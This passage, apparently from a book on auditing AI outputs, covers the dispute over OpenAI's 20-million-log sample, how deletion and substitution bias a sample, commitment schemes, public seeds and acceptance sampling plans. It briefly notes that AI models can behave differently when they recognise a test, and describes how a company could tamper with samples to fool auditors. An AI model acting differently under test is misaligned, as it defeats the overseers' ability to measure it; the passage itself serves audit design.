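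OpenAI was right about the statistics. The smaller sample later yielded 24 matches, which gives a relative margin of error of about 42%. Six times as many logs with the same match rate would have reduced the margin to about 17%, but would not have recovered any deleted conversations.

After spending months removing personal details, OpenAI declined to hand over the full sample and proposed using keyword searches to narrow it. Wang's *Order* of November 2025 rejected this proposal and directed OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, whether or not it had previously agreed to. Wang noted that OpenAI had relied on a ruling in a case against Anthropic to justify its sampling method, but had not explained why it shouldn't follow the same judge's later order to produce the whole sample in that case.

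OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, as the publishers conceded, more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about infringing outputs. But the publishers had a good reason to want them all. With only the results of a keyword search, they could still have calculated a rate out of 20 million, but they could not have checked how many relevant conversations the search had missed, because OpenAI would have withheld those as irrelevant. The party whose outputs are being examined shouldn't be the only one to decide which are worth examining. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

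### Deletion, substitution and redaction

The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) filed a motion for sanctions on July 9, 2026, over what happened to the 20 million logs. Much of the public copy is blacked out, and it gives only their side. They allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations after the Times sued, and that it made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also allege that it destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, and disclaimed control over business customers' logs. If so, the sampling frame was the surviving consumer conversations, not ChatGPT's output as a whole.

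The publishers also say that after the selection, OpenAI replaced over a million of the chosen logs because it had deleted the originals despite the preservation order, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They put the total at 10% of the sample and in one place at more than two million, but their itemised figures add up to about 1.73 million, or 8.7%.

Replacing a missing record with another random one keeps the sample at its planned size, but it also hides the fact that records are missing. The replacements can only come from surviving records, so if the lost conversations were unusual, the sample is biased towards ordinary ones. News Plaintiffs argue that the substitutions biased the sample in this way, leaving too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question. Their expert's figures on this are redacted, so outsiders can't judge the size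 of the effect.

The first version of the sample, delivered in December 2025, contained 19 billion redactions, an average of 950 per conversation. OpenAI had applied them with an AI tool. Redaction makes a search undercount copied text, since software looking for a run of words from an article won't find it if some of those words are blacked out. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, though the publishers say it still obscured many of their names and domains.

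News Plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of negotiating over the sample while hiding what it knew. OpenAI had told the court that it had no existing way to search a large set of logs for specific content. News Plaintiffs say it had already built such tools for an internal programme called Project Giraffe, and that by June 2023 it had 78 million conversations with the personal details removed. If so, OpenAI could have known roughly what a sample would contain before it argued about the size and period. An auditor should assume that a company has looked at its own records, and should ask for the results of any earlier searches before agreeing on a design.

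On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she put off a decision on sanctions. OpenAI had called such collections unrepresentative and incomplete, which is a fair objection to calculating a rate from them but not to using them to find examples. Each side has stressed representativeness when it suited its case, the publishers to attack the 20 million logs and OpenAI to attack the others.

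### Twenty-four matches

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to decide the case without a trial, relying on the disputed sample. Its expert had searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). That is 1.2 instances per million conversations.

If we take the sample at face value, the 95% confidence interval for a count of 24 runs from about 15 to 36, which puts the true rate between roughly 0.8 and 1.8 per million conversations. At the central estimate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 matches. OpenAI has good grounds for calling regurgitation rare in the sampled conversations.

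The brief also reports that the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates, from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. These can't all be shares of the same 20 million conversations, because 0.000002% of 20 million is less than half a conversation. At least one expert must have used a different denominator, so readers can't properly compare the rates without knowing each denominator. Agreement between experts who search overlapping sets of surviving logs also provides no evidence about the logs that are gone.

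PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* cites another count from the same brief, of 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations. The 108 million matches the 20 million plus the 88 million ordered in March. The resulting rate is 0.6 per million, about half the earlier one, but it isn't an estimate for any clear population because the conversations combine a sample meant to be random with collections that OpenAI assembled for its own purposes.

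Missing conversations could matter far more than sampling error. Let *m* be the share of all conversations that are missing, and let *k* be how many times likelier a missing conversation is to contain a match than a surviving one. Then:

$$\frac{\text{true rate}}{\text{measured rate}} = (1-m) + mk$$

If a third of conversations were missing and those were ten times as likely to contain a match, the true rate would be four times the measured one, or 4.8 per million. That is well outside the interval of 0.8 to 1.8. Other combinations give these multiples of the measured rate:

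| Share missing | Twice as likely to match | Ten times as likely | A hundred times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.45 | 5.95 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| One third | 1.33 | 4 | 34 |

OpenAI has told the publishers what share of conversations it deleted, but the public can't see the figure because it is redacted in the publishers' motion. The result of the exercise that might have indicated how the deleted conversations differ from the rest is also redacted. If few conversations are missing, or if people delete them for ordinary privacy reasons, the rate of 1.2 matches per million conversations may be close to the truth. If the true rate were four times higher, regurgitation would still be very rare per conversation, but ten billion conversations would contain about 48,000 matches.

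News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. They also want it to find, and tell the jury, that the logs contain or would have contained "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of their material. They would keep the right to use conversations from the sample as examples, but not as a representative set. If their account of the deletions is accurate, the first request is appropriate, since a party that damaged a sample shouldn't benefit from the rate it produces. The statistics can't support the second request, because missing records make the rate uncertain but don't show that it was high. A court that made this finding would be imposing a penalty for the loss.

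OpenAI filed its opposition in August. It accused the publishers of wanting an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), it argued that its practices were routine and that the publishers had mischaracterised them. No ruling on the motion had emerged by early December 2026. PPC Land reports that the publishers have held back their request for judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs until the court decides the motion.

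### The attempts that failed

Claimants can also be selective about the outputs they disclose. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of letting its chatbot Claude reproduce song lyrics. They disclosed about 5,000 pairs of prompts and outputs from their investigation, but not the failed attempts, and the two sides have fought over the investigators' remaining prompts. The disclosed pairs would look the same whether Claude had reproduced lyrics in 5,000 of 6,000 attempts (83%) or 5,000 of 5 million (0.1%), so they can't establish how often it does so when prompted that way.

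OpenAI has a similar complaint about Exhibit J, the part of the Times's lawsuit that shows ChatGPT reproducing Times articles. In March 2026 it asked Wang to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The Times's lawyer had already conceded in court that the exhibit was not meant to show how an average user would use the model.

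That concession largely settles what Exhibit J can prove. One genuine output is enough to show that a model can reproduce an article, however many attempts it took, so a claimant who only wants to show this can reasonably keep the failures private. But a claimant who wants to argue that the model does so frequently must disclose every attempt, including abandoned ones, and the settings used. American law often protects the work lawyers do to prepare a case, so a court won't necessarily order the claimant to disclose the failures, but it can still refuse to infer a rate from the successes alone.

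Tests run by a defendant's expert need the same scrutiny. OpenAI reports that its expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and got no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. Choosing the articles at random is a strength, but the expert still chose how to prompt the model. A test of this size can also miss regurgitation that does occur. Even if the outputs were independent, it would find nothing about one time in 20 if the true rate were 44 per million, more than 35 times the rate in the logs. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts and configurations unavailable in the consumer chatbot. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles concerned. That measures what a determined person can extract, which ordinary users may never try to do.

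A July 2026 order requires Anthropic to preserve 500 million randomly chosen Claude records, plus others selected by keyword. This is a sensible compromise between keeping everything and keeping only what one side thinks is relevant. An analyst can estimate the match rate from the random records. At 1.2 matches per million, they would contain about 600 matches, enough for a relative margin of error of around 8%. The keyword-selected records can supply more examples, but pooling them with the random records would overstate the rate, because the keywords pick out the conversations most likely to match.

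### Why inspecting the sample is not enough

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) showed how a dishonest company could tamper with a sample and evade an auditor who compares it with what is known about the population. The company in the paper treats groups of people unequally and publishes a sample of its decisions to prove that it is fair. It selects decisions so that the groups appear to fare equally, while keeping the sample as close as possible to the full data in every other respect. Statistical tests had difficulty telling the doctored sample from an honest one.

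Hiding defects by deleting records is even easier when defects are rare. Removing all 24 matches from the OpenAI sample would leave 19,999,976 conversations with practically the same mix of dates, lengths and topics. An auditor who compared those features would find nothing wrong, and the measured rate would be zero.

*Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?*, by Godinot and colleagues (2024), considers a platform that can change its model after an audit, provided the new version still gives the answers the auditor recorded. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling for estimating properties such as equal treatment of groups. An auditor facing such a platform therefore does better to protect the random draw than to look for clever questions.

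### Fixing the list before the draw

The most useful protection is to make the company commit to its list of records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will check. The company can do this without revealing the records' contents by using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

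At the end of the month, the company computes a fingerprint for every output, after adding random characters to each so that nobody can identify a short reply by guessing. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats the process until only one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The company publishes the final fingerprint and the number of records. When the auditor requests an output, the company supplies it with the neighbouring fingerprints on its path up the tree, and the auditor checks that they lead to the published value. For ten billion outputs, the path has only 34 steps. An edited output fails this check, and so does a substitute for a deleted one, because it won't match that position in the tree.

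A commitment can't show that the original list was complete. To check this, the auditor can compare the number of records with billing data or network traffic. The auditor can also plant conversations by using the service under ordinary accounts, then check that they appear in the list. If the company had left out a random 1% of records, at least one of 300 planted conversations would be missing about 95% of the time. A company that removes only defective outputs would pass this test unless some of the planted conversations contained defects.

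The next step is to draw the sample using a seed that neither side controls. Computers usually draw random samples by starting from a seed, a number that determines the whole selection. A company that picks its own seed can try many privately and use the one that gives the best result. With a true defect rate of 3% and samples of 400, only about one draw in 500 contains three defects or fewer. But a company that tried 1,000 seeds would have nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one such draw. It could then report a defect rate of 0.75% or less and truthfully say that a random number generator chose the sample.

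Colorado's election officials select ballots for audit by rolling ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed. Anyone can then use published software to work out which ballots the auditors must inspect. An audit of AI outputs can use the same method, but the company must commit to the list of records before it learns the seed. Otherwise, it can arrange the records so that the defective ones fall in positions that the draw will miss.

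A random draw at the end of the month misses conversations that users have already deleted. The auditor can avoid this by sampling live traffic. The company would send a fingerprint of each output to the auditor's computer as soon as the model produced it, and the computer would select a random few to keep. The fingerprint would commit the company to each output before it learned whether that output had been chosen. At a rate of one in a million, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages in mid-2025 would have yielded 2,500 outputs a day. OpenAI already keeps conversations marked for deletion for about 30 days, so reviewers could judge the chosen ones within that period and retain only their verdicts. Strangers would still read some conversations that users thought they had deleted, and the company should tell users this in advance.

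Unannounced draws also stop a company from preparing for an inspection. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI models can likewise behave differently when they recognise a test. A sample of real users' conversations avoids most of this problem because the auditor chooses the outputs after the model has produced them.

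### Counting what is missing

Some records will be missing however careful everyone is, and an auditor should never replace them without disclosing it. At a minimum, the auditor should report how many of the selected outputs were unavailable and calculate the defect rate under the best and worst assumptions about them. Suppose an auditor draws 400 outputs, the company can produce only 380, and 12 of those are defective. The sample's defect rate would be 3% if all 20 missing outputs were sound and 8% if all were defective. This range does not include the usual sampling error, which adds further uncertainty.

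Election auditors sometimes assume the worst about missing ballots. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) describes a method for handling ballots that appear in the official inventory but that nobody can find. The method treats each one as if it contained whatever vote would cast most doubt on the reported result. If an audit still confirms the winner, the lost ballots can't have changed the outcome. Applied to AI outputs, the rule also removes the incentive to lose records, because a missing output counts against the company at least as heavily as a defective one. It would be unfair to apply the rule to conversations that users deleted, unless the company could have sampled them first.

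American courts have a more cautious version. Under the federal rule that News Plaintiffs invoke, a judge may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of it. Otherwise, the judge can order only what is needed to repair the harm.

The worst case is much less informative when defects are rare. If every one of the 1.73 million logs that OpenAI allegedly replaced had contained a match, the rate in the original selection would have been about 8.7%, roughly 72,000 times the reported figure, which is implausible. It is more useful to calculate how different the missing records would have to be to change the conclusion. For the true rate to be 10 per million, the replaced logs would have to be about 86 times as likely as the surviving ones to contain a match. If a third of all conversations were missing, they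 would have to be only 23 times as likely.

A judge can at least argue about whether 23 times is plausible. A random sample of any missing records that survive would be much better evidence. OpenAI still holds deleted conversations from the months when the preservation order was in force, so a sample of only those could estimate how much more likely deleted conversations were to contain a match, at least for mid-2025.

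## Setting a pass-or-fail rule for a batch of outputs

Suppose a company uses AI to summarise medical records and delivers 10,000 summaries a week to a hospital. The hospital's reviewers check a random sample that the company can't tamper with and find a few defects. The hospital must then decide whether to use the summaries or send them back. With acceptance sampling, the two sides agree on a rule for that decision before anyone sees the sample, rather than estimating the defect rate and then arguing about what to do.

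Here the lot is one week's summaries. Reviewers check a random sample of *n*, and the hospital accepts the lot if they find at most *c* defects. The contract should specify what happens if the hospital rejects the lot, such as a full review at the company's expense.

### The operating characteristic curve

If a share *p* of the lot is defective, the chance that it passes is the chance of drawing at most *c* defects:

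$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term of the sum is the probability of finding exactly *k* defects. The formula works well unless the sample is more than about a tenth of the lot, in which case statisticians use the hypergeometric distribution. The formula also assumes that the draws are independent. Reading five replies in each of 93 conversations does not give 465 independent outputs, because a model that makes a mistake early in a conversation often repeats it.

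A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of accepting a lot against the lot's defect rate. It starts at 100% for a lot with no defects and falls as the rate rises. According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, the name came from an American army ballistics laboratory just before the Second World War. Ideally the curve would drop straight from 100% to zero at the highest tolerable rate, but only an error-free review of every output could achieve that. A larger sample makes the curve steeper.

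An auditor chooses a plan by fixing two points on the curve. One is the acceptable quality level, at which a lot should nearly always pass, and the chance of rejecting a lot there is the producer's risk. The other is the rejectable quality level, at which a lot should nearly always fail, and the chance of accepting a lot there is the consumer's risk. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% as the standard producer's risk and 10% as the standard consumer's risk.

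Suppose the hospital and the company agree on those risks, with an acceptable level of 0.5% and a rejectable level of 2%. To find the smallest plan, the auditor starts with *c* = 0 and raises it until one sample size keeps both risks within their limits. If the plan allows no defects, the hospital needs at least 114 summaries to keep its risk to 10%, but the company's risk exceeds 5% with more than 10. Allowing four defects nearly works, since the hospital needs at least 398 summaries and the company can accept at most 395. If the plan allows five, the hospital needs 462, and the company's risk is about 3%. Rounding up gives a plan of 465 summaries with at most 5 defects.

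When a lot's defect rate falls between the two levels, whether it passes depends heavily on luck. A lot with a defect rate of about 1.2% has roughly even odds of passing. The hospital can narrow this range by moving the levels closer together, but the required sample grows quickly. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example of a lot of 500 items with an acceptable level of 5%. A rejectable level of 15% requires a sample of 51, while lowering it to 8% raises the sample to 226, nearly half the lot.

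A contract that says only that "defects must not exceed 2%" leaves out the most important choice, which is whether 2% is the rejectable level or the acceptable level. Both sides could sincerely agree to it and mean different things. If 2% is the rejectable level, the hospital allows 5 defects in a sample of 465, and the company has to keep its defect rate near 0.5% to pass reliably. If 2% is the acceptable level, a plan that passes lots with 2% defects 95% of the time has to allow 14 defects in the same sample.

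### Why allowing no defects is a poor rule

Many people's first instinct is to accept a lot only if the sample is perfect. A zero-defect plan with the same rejectable level of 2% needs only 114 summaries, about a quarter as many. The hospital gets the same protection at 2%, but the company fares much worse:

| True defect rate | Chance of passing: 465 outputs, at most 5 defects | Chance of passing: 114 outputs, no defects |
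|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 97% | 56% |
| 1% | 68% | 32% |
| 1.5% | 30% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 3% |

The zero-defect plan rejects about 44% of lots at the acceptable level. To pass 95% of the time, the company would have to cut its defect rate to about 0.045%, or one summary in 2,200. The plan is also more likely to pass very bad lots, accepting 3% of those with a 3% defect rate. It can still make sense for a small check on a supplier whose defects are extremely rare, or where rejecting a good lot does little harm.

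*Statistical Quality Control* attributes the popularity of zero-defect plans to the "illusion" that a perfect sample means a perfect lot. A clean sample of 114 is compatible with a defect rate of 2%, or 200 bad summaries in the week's delivery. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that AI practitioners are commonly advised to build test suites of 10 to 50 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, which they usually aren't, 50 clean results would, at 95% confidence, rule out only defect rates above about 6%.

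An acceptance test needs a fresh sample, and even then a pass may mean only that the defect didn't come up. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes programs that a language model wrote and then revised, each against a sample of data. Of the 650 that scored perfectly on their own samples, 40 failed on independent samples of the same size. The paper also covers 60 programs with no rule for a situation that was missing from the data used to write them. The 35 whose acceptance sample happened to include that situation failed, and the other 25 passed.

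The consumer's risk is the chance that a lot at the rejectable level will pass. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) misreads it as the chance that an accepted batch meets the acceptable level. How many accepted lots are bad depends on the share of the supplier's lots that are bad. Suppose every lot has a defect rate of either 0.5% or 2%, and the hospital uses the 465-summary plan. About 1% of accepted lots will be bad if the supplier sends one bad lot in ten, and 47% if it sends nine in ten.

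### Reviewing fewer outputs

Dodge and Romig developed the classic plans at Bell Telephone Laboratories, publishing their method in 1929 and fuller tables in 1941. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Use of Process Oriented AOQL and LTPD Sampling Plans* (2023) explains that their tables offer two kinds of protection. One limits the risk of accepting any particular bad lot, as in the hospital's plan. The other limits the average defect rate after inspection, assuming that inspectors check every item in rejected lots and replace the defective ones.

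With lots of 10,000 summaries and the 465-summary plan, the average defect rate after such corrections cannot exceed about 0.65%, whatever steady rate the company delivers. When the company's rate is low, there are few defects to begin with, and when it is high, the hospital rejects most lots and reviewers correct them. Reviewers check an average of about 760 summaries a week at a 0.5% rate and about 9,100 at 2%. This approach only works for outputs that can wait for review, and it assumes that reviewers catch every defect.

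Dodge and Romig's double sampling saves effort when a lot is clearly good or bad. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the single plan for a lot of 1,000 requires inspecting 134 items and allows up to 3 defects. Under the double plan, the inspector checks 88 items, accepts the lot if there is at most 1 defect, and rejects it if there are 4 or more. After 2 or 3 defects, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the lot if the total is at most 4. The consumer's risk is just under 8% for both plans, but the double plan lowers the producer's risk from 3.4% to 1.9%. It requires about 106 inspections on average when 1% of items are defective, and about 131 when 3% are. Its main drawback is the delay when each inspection takes days, as some food tests do, but reviewers of AI outputs can usually read the second sample the same afternoon.

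Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed during the Second World War, takes this further by deciding after every item whether to stop. For the hospital, the reviewer keeps a running ratio of how likely the results would be at a 2% defect rate and at 0.5%. A defect is four times as likely at 2%, so each one multiplies the ratio by 4. Each sound summary multiplies it by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. With α for the producer's risk and β for the consumer's, the test stops at these limits:

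$$\text{accept if ratio} \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} \approx 0.105, \qquad \text{reject if ratio} \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = 18$$

The reviewer can accept the lot after 149 sound summaries in a row, and each defect postpones acceptance by about 92 summaries. Two defects are never enough to reject the lot, because they raise the ratio to at most 16, but a third is enough if it comes within the first 86 summaries. For a lot at either quality level, the test needs roughly 250 summaries on average, compared with 465 for the single plan. It takes longest for lots between those levels, averaging around 380 summaries near a 1.1% defect rate, and an unlucky run can last much longer.

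### How much acceptance sampling saves

Klie and colleagues applied these methods to annotated data, the labelled examples that developers use to train and test AI models. They compared acceptance sampling with estimating the error rate for batches of 1,000 labels. Acceptance sampling could cut the sample size by up to about half. Sequential plans with a cap on their length reduced it the most, and single plans reduced it less.

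They also simulated the plans on two real datasets. CoNLL 2003, which marks names in news text, had errors in 6.4% of its sentences. With an acceptable level of 1% and a rejectable level of 3%, the capped sequential plan needed about 92 sentences on average to reject it. The single plan needed 585, and estimating the error rate to within 1 percentage point needed at least 803. CoNLL 2003 was an easy case because its error rate was so far above the rejectable level. IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, had an error rate of 2%. With looser levels of 2% and 5%, the single plan needed 305 reviews, while estimating the error rate to within 2 points needed as few as 260. The sequential plan averaged 155 reviews with the cap and 620 without it.

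A pass-or-fail rule doesn't estimate the defect rate, so Klie and colleagues overstate its guarantees when they describe them as the same as those of estimating the rate. A hospital that wants to know whether this month's outputs were worse than last month's should estimate the rate, even if that takes more work.

### Standards and switching rules

A single passing batch is weak evidence about a supplier, but a series of results can reveal a good deal. The main international standard, ISO 2859-1, therefore makes inspection stricter or looser as results come in. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces the standard back to the American military standard MIL-STD-105. The third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), replaces one from 1999. It covers data and records as well as manufactured goods, so applying it to AI outputs is only a small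 extension.

Inspection starts at the normal level. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises the established rules:

- If two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, the inspector switches to a tightened plan, which is harder to pass.
- Five consecutive passes on the tightened plan restore normal inspection, but five failures on it stop sampling inspection altogether.
- A good enough run on normal inspection, measured by a score of at least 30, earns a reduced plan, and one failure on that plan ends it.

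These rules help catch middling-quality lots that a single plan often misses. The hospital's 465-summary plan passes a lot with a 1% defect rate 68% of the time. If the company delivered lots like that every week, there would be about a 50% chance that at least two of the first five would fail, which would trigger tightened inspection. With a 0.5% defect rate, the chance would be less than 1%.

The 2026 edition added skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors check only some lots. According to the final draft, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), a supplier can qualify after 10 consecutive lots meet the criteria, and inspectors then check lots at random at a rate of two in five. This is risky for AI services that change often. If an update made the model much worse, there would be a 60% chance that inspectors skipped the first affected lot, and about a 22% chance that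 they skipped all of the first three.

Another standard, ISO 28596, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), is written for audits, including audits of financial records. It sets out two-stage plans in which a batch passes after the first stage only if the first sample contains no defects. The sample size depends partly on how much the auditor trusts the organisation. With a tolerable defect rate of 3% and the lowest confidence setting, 70%, the first sample is 60 items at low trust and 40 at high trust. The standard allows high trust only where there is strong evidence of good performance, and requires low trust where there is no experience. A company that replaces its model should arguably go back to low trust, because its good record is for the old model.

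The standard's examples also show that passing an audit can prove little about the defect rate. In one, an auditor with high trust and a tolerable rate of 5% checks 32 delivery records, finds them all properly signed, and accepts the whole year's purchases. If 5% of the records were defective, a sample of 32 would still contain no defects about 19% of the time. In another, also with a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor finds 11 wrong valuations in 237 and accepts the inventory. The estimated rate is 4.6%, but treating the 237 as one ordinary sample gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 8%. That might be good enough when the auditor has other evidence, but the result doesn't prove that the rate is below 5%.

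### What counts as a lot

ISO's final draft defines a lot as items made "under essentially the same conditions", and its scheme is for a series of lots from one producer using one production process. For an AI service, those conditions include the model version, the company's standing instructions to it, and any tools or documents it can use. A change in any of these should normally start a new lot, and a major change should start a new series and reset the switching record. The mix of requests also matters, so a hospital that adds its cancer ward to the service mid-month should treat that ward's summaries as a separate lot.

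Suppose the company replaces its model for the last quarter of a month, and the defect rate jumps from 0.5% to 3%. The rate for the whole month is about 1.1%, so a single monthly lot would pass the 465-summary plan about 58% of the time. A separate lot for the new model would pass only 0.5% of the time.

Smaller lots reveal changes sooner but require more reviewing overall, because the sample a lot needs hardly depends on its size. Using the hospital's plan every day instead of once a month means reviewing about 14,000 summaries in 30 days. Sampling a fixed percentage of each lot would avoid this extra work, but it gives a supplier with bad products an incentive to deliver them in small lots. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of a buyer who inspects 10% of each lot and accepts the lot only if the sample has no defects. If 4% of the items are defective, a lot of 50 passes 81%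 of the time and a lot of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time.

The company also shouldn't be able to choose the boundaries after seeing the results, or to ask for another draw if its lot fails. A lot with a 2% defect rate has about a 10% chance of passing the hospital's plan on one attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. ISO's audit standard allows resubmission only if everyone concerned agrees and the buyer is satisfied that the supplier has removed or replaced all the defective items.

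### Checking a continuous stream

Some outputs don't fall naturally into lots. In 1943 Dodge published a plan for continuous production that doesn't need them. Inspectors check every item until they find *i* in a row without a defect. They then check only a random fraction *f* of the items until they find a defect, after which they go back to checking every item.

The hospital could use this plan if it held each summary until a reviewer had either checked it or let it through. Suppose it sets *i* to 200 and *f* to 5%. If the defect rate is 0.5%, getting 200 sound summaries in a row takes about 345 reviews on average. At 2%, it takes about 2,800. The long-run share of summaries that people review is:

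$$F = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

This is 13% when *p* is 0.5% and 75% when *p* is 2%, so the workload rises automatically as the model gets worse. If reviewers correct every defect they find, the defect rate in the summaries that reach doctors averages *p*(1 − *F*), which is at most about 0.76% for any steady *p*.

However, that limit is only a long-run average. If the rate rose to 2% just after reviewers had switched to checking 5%, an average of 1,000 summaries would be produced before they found a defect, about 20 of them defective. The plan suits summaries or code changes that can wait for approval. Chatbot replies usually can't wait, unless software does most of the checking.

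### Looking every day

Checking more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. The hospital's plan rejects about 3% of lots with a defect rate of 0.5%, the acceptable level. If the hospital used the plan every day, a company that stayed at exactly that rate would still fail at least once in about 61% of 30-day months. The switching rules partly deal with this by allowing an occasional failure before inspection tightens.

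Adding each day's results to a running total doesn't solve the problem. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true rate 5% of the time if the auditor calculates it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor recalculates it after each of 20 equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 25%. With 100 batches it is about 37%, and it keeps rising with more batches. Someone who wants a particular result can stop on a day when the results favor it.

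A confidence sequence prevents this by giving an interval after each output, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee therefore holds whenever the evaluator stops. The evaluator can check the estimate after every output and stop as soon as it is precise enough.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against each possible defect rate. To test a rate of 1%, the gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether each output will be defective, at odds that would be fair if the rate really were 1%. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting lasts. If it does reach $20, the auditor rules out 1%. The rates not yet ruled out form the current interval.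 For a gambler who starts by treating every defect rate as equally plausible, the auditor rules out *p* after finding *d* defects in *n* outputs if:

$$\binom{n}{d}\, p^d (1-p)^{n-d} \le \frac{1}{20(n+1)}$$

For 12 defects in 400 outputs, this gives a range from about 0.8% to 7.3%, compared with 1.6% to 5.2% for the ordinary interval. The range is wider because it stays valid no matter when the auditor looks at the results. An auditor who expected a rate of around 3% from the start could choose bets that narrow it to about 1.1% to 6.2%. The interval is valid as long as the choice of bets doesn't depend on outputs the auditor has yet to see, and a poor choice only makes it wider.

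Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *E-valuator* (2025) uses the same kind of betting evidence, known as e-values, to test the work of AI agents while it is in progress. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* addresses audits in which the examiner uses earlier results to choose the next test.

A confidence sequence for a fixed rate assumes that the rate stays the same. After six months of good results, a running total would respond slowly to a bad update, so an auditor should start a new sequence whenever the company changes the model. The auditor can use other tests to look for the point at which an unannounced change shifted the rate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes methods that flag any change from those that target only harmful ones. The difference matters for AI services because users' requests change constantly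 and most of those changes are harmless.

### Deming's objection

In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), Deming argued that buyers should stop using acceptance sampling as a routine. He thought they should usually inspect either everything or nothing, and work on improving the process that produces the defects.

His argument is strongest when the process is stable. If each summary independently has a 4% chance of being defective, the rest of the lot has an expected defect rate of 4% no matter how many defects turn up in the sample. *Statistical Quality Control* works through a similar case, in which an inspector checks 5 items from each lot of 50 and the buyer rejects the lot if any of the 5 are defective. The buyer rejects 18.5% of lots, yet the accepted ones are still 3.6% defective. That small improvement comes entirely from the five inspected items, which were all sound. The uninspected items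 in each rejected lot are about as good as the lots the buyer accepted.

Deming compared the cost of inspecting one item with the cost of letting a defect through. If the inspection cost divided by the defect cost is less than the defect rate, inspecting everything is cheaper. Otherwise, the buyer should inspect nothing. If a review costs $2 and a defective medical summary causes $10,000 of harm on average, the hospital should review every summary whenever the defect rate is above 0.02%. For a chatbot reply where a defect costs the user ten cents, no defect rate would justify a $2 review.

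The best reply to Deming is that buyers often don't know whether the process is stable or what its defect rate is. A sample then does provide evidence about the rest of the lot, because it helps show whether the defect rate was high or low that week. AI services seem especially likely to have bad weeks, since one update can change every output. Deming's alternative can also require reviewing every output, which is impossible for a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day.

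Dodge also had a partial answer. NIST notes that in 1969 he distinguished acceptance sampling, which judges the lot at hand, from acceptance quality control, a broader system for encouraging better production. ISO 2859-1 belongs to that broader tradition. According to ISO's final draft, the scheme is meant to use the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected lots to make producers keep their average quality up. That pressure can work even on a stable process if the producer is able to improve it.

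Deming's objection still applies to a hospital that has used the same model for a year, with similar patients and a steady defect rate of 1%. Its 465-summary plan would reject about a third of the lots, and those lots would be no worse than the others. The hospital would do better to find out what causes the defects and save the pass-or-fail test for the next model update.

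## Choosing a sample size when defects are rare

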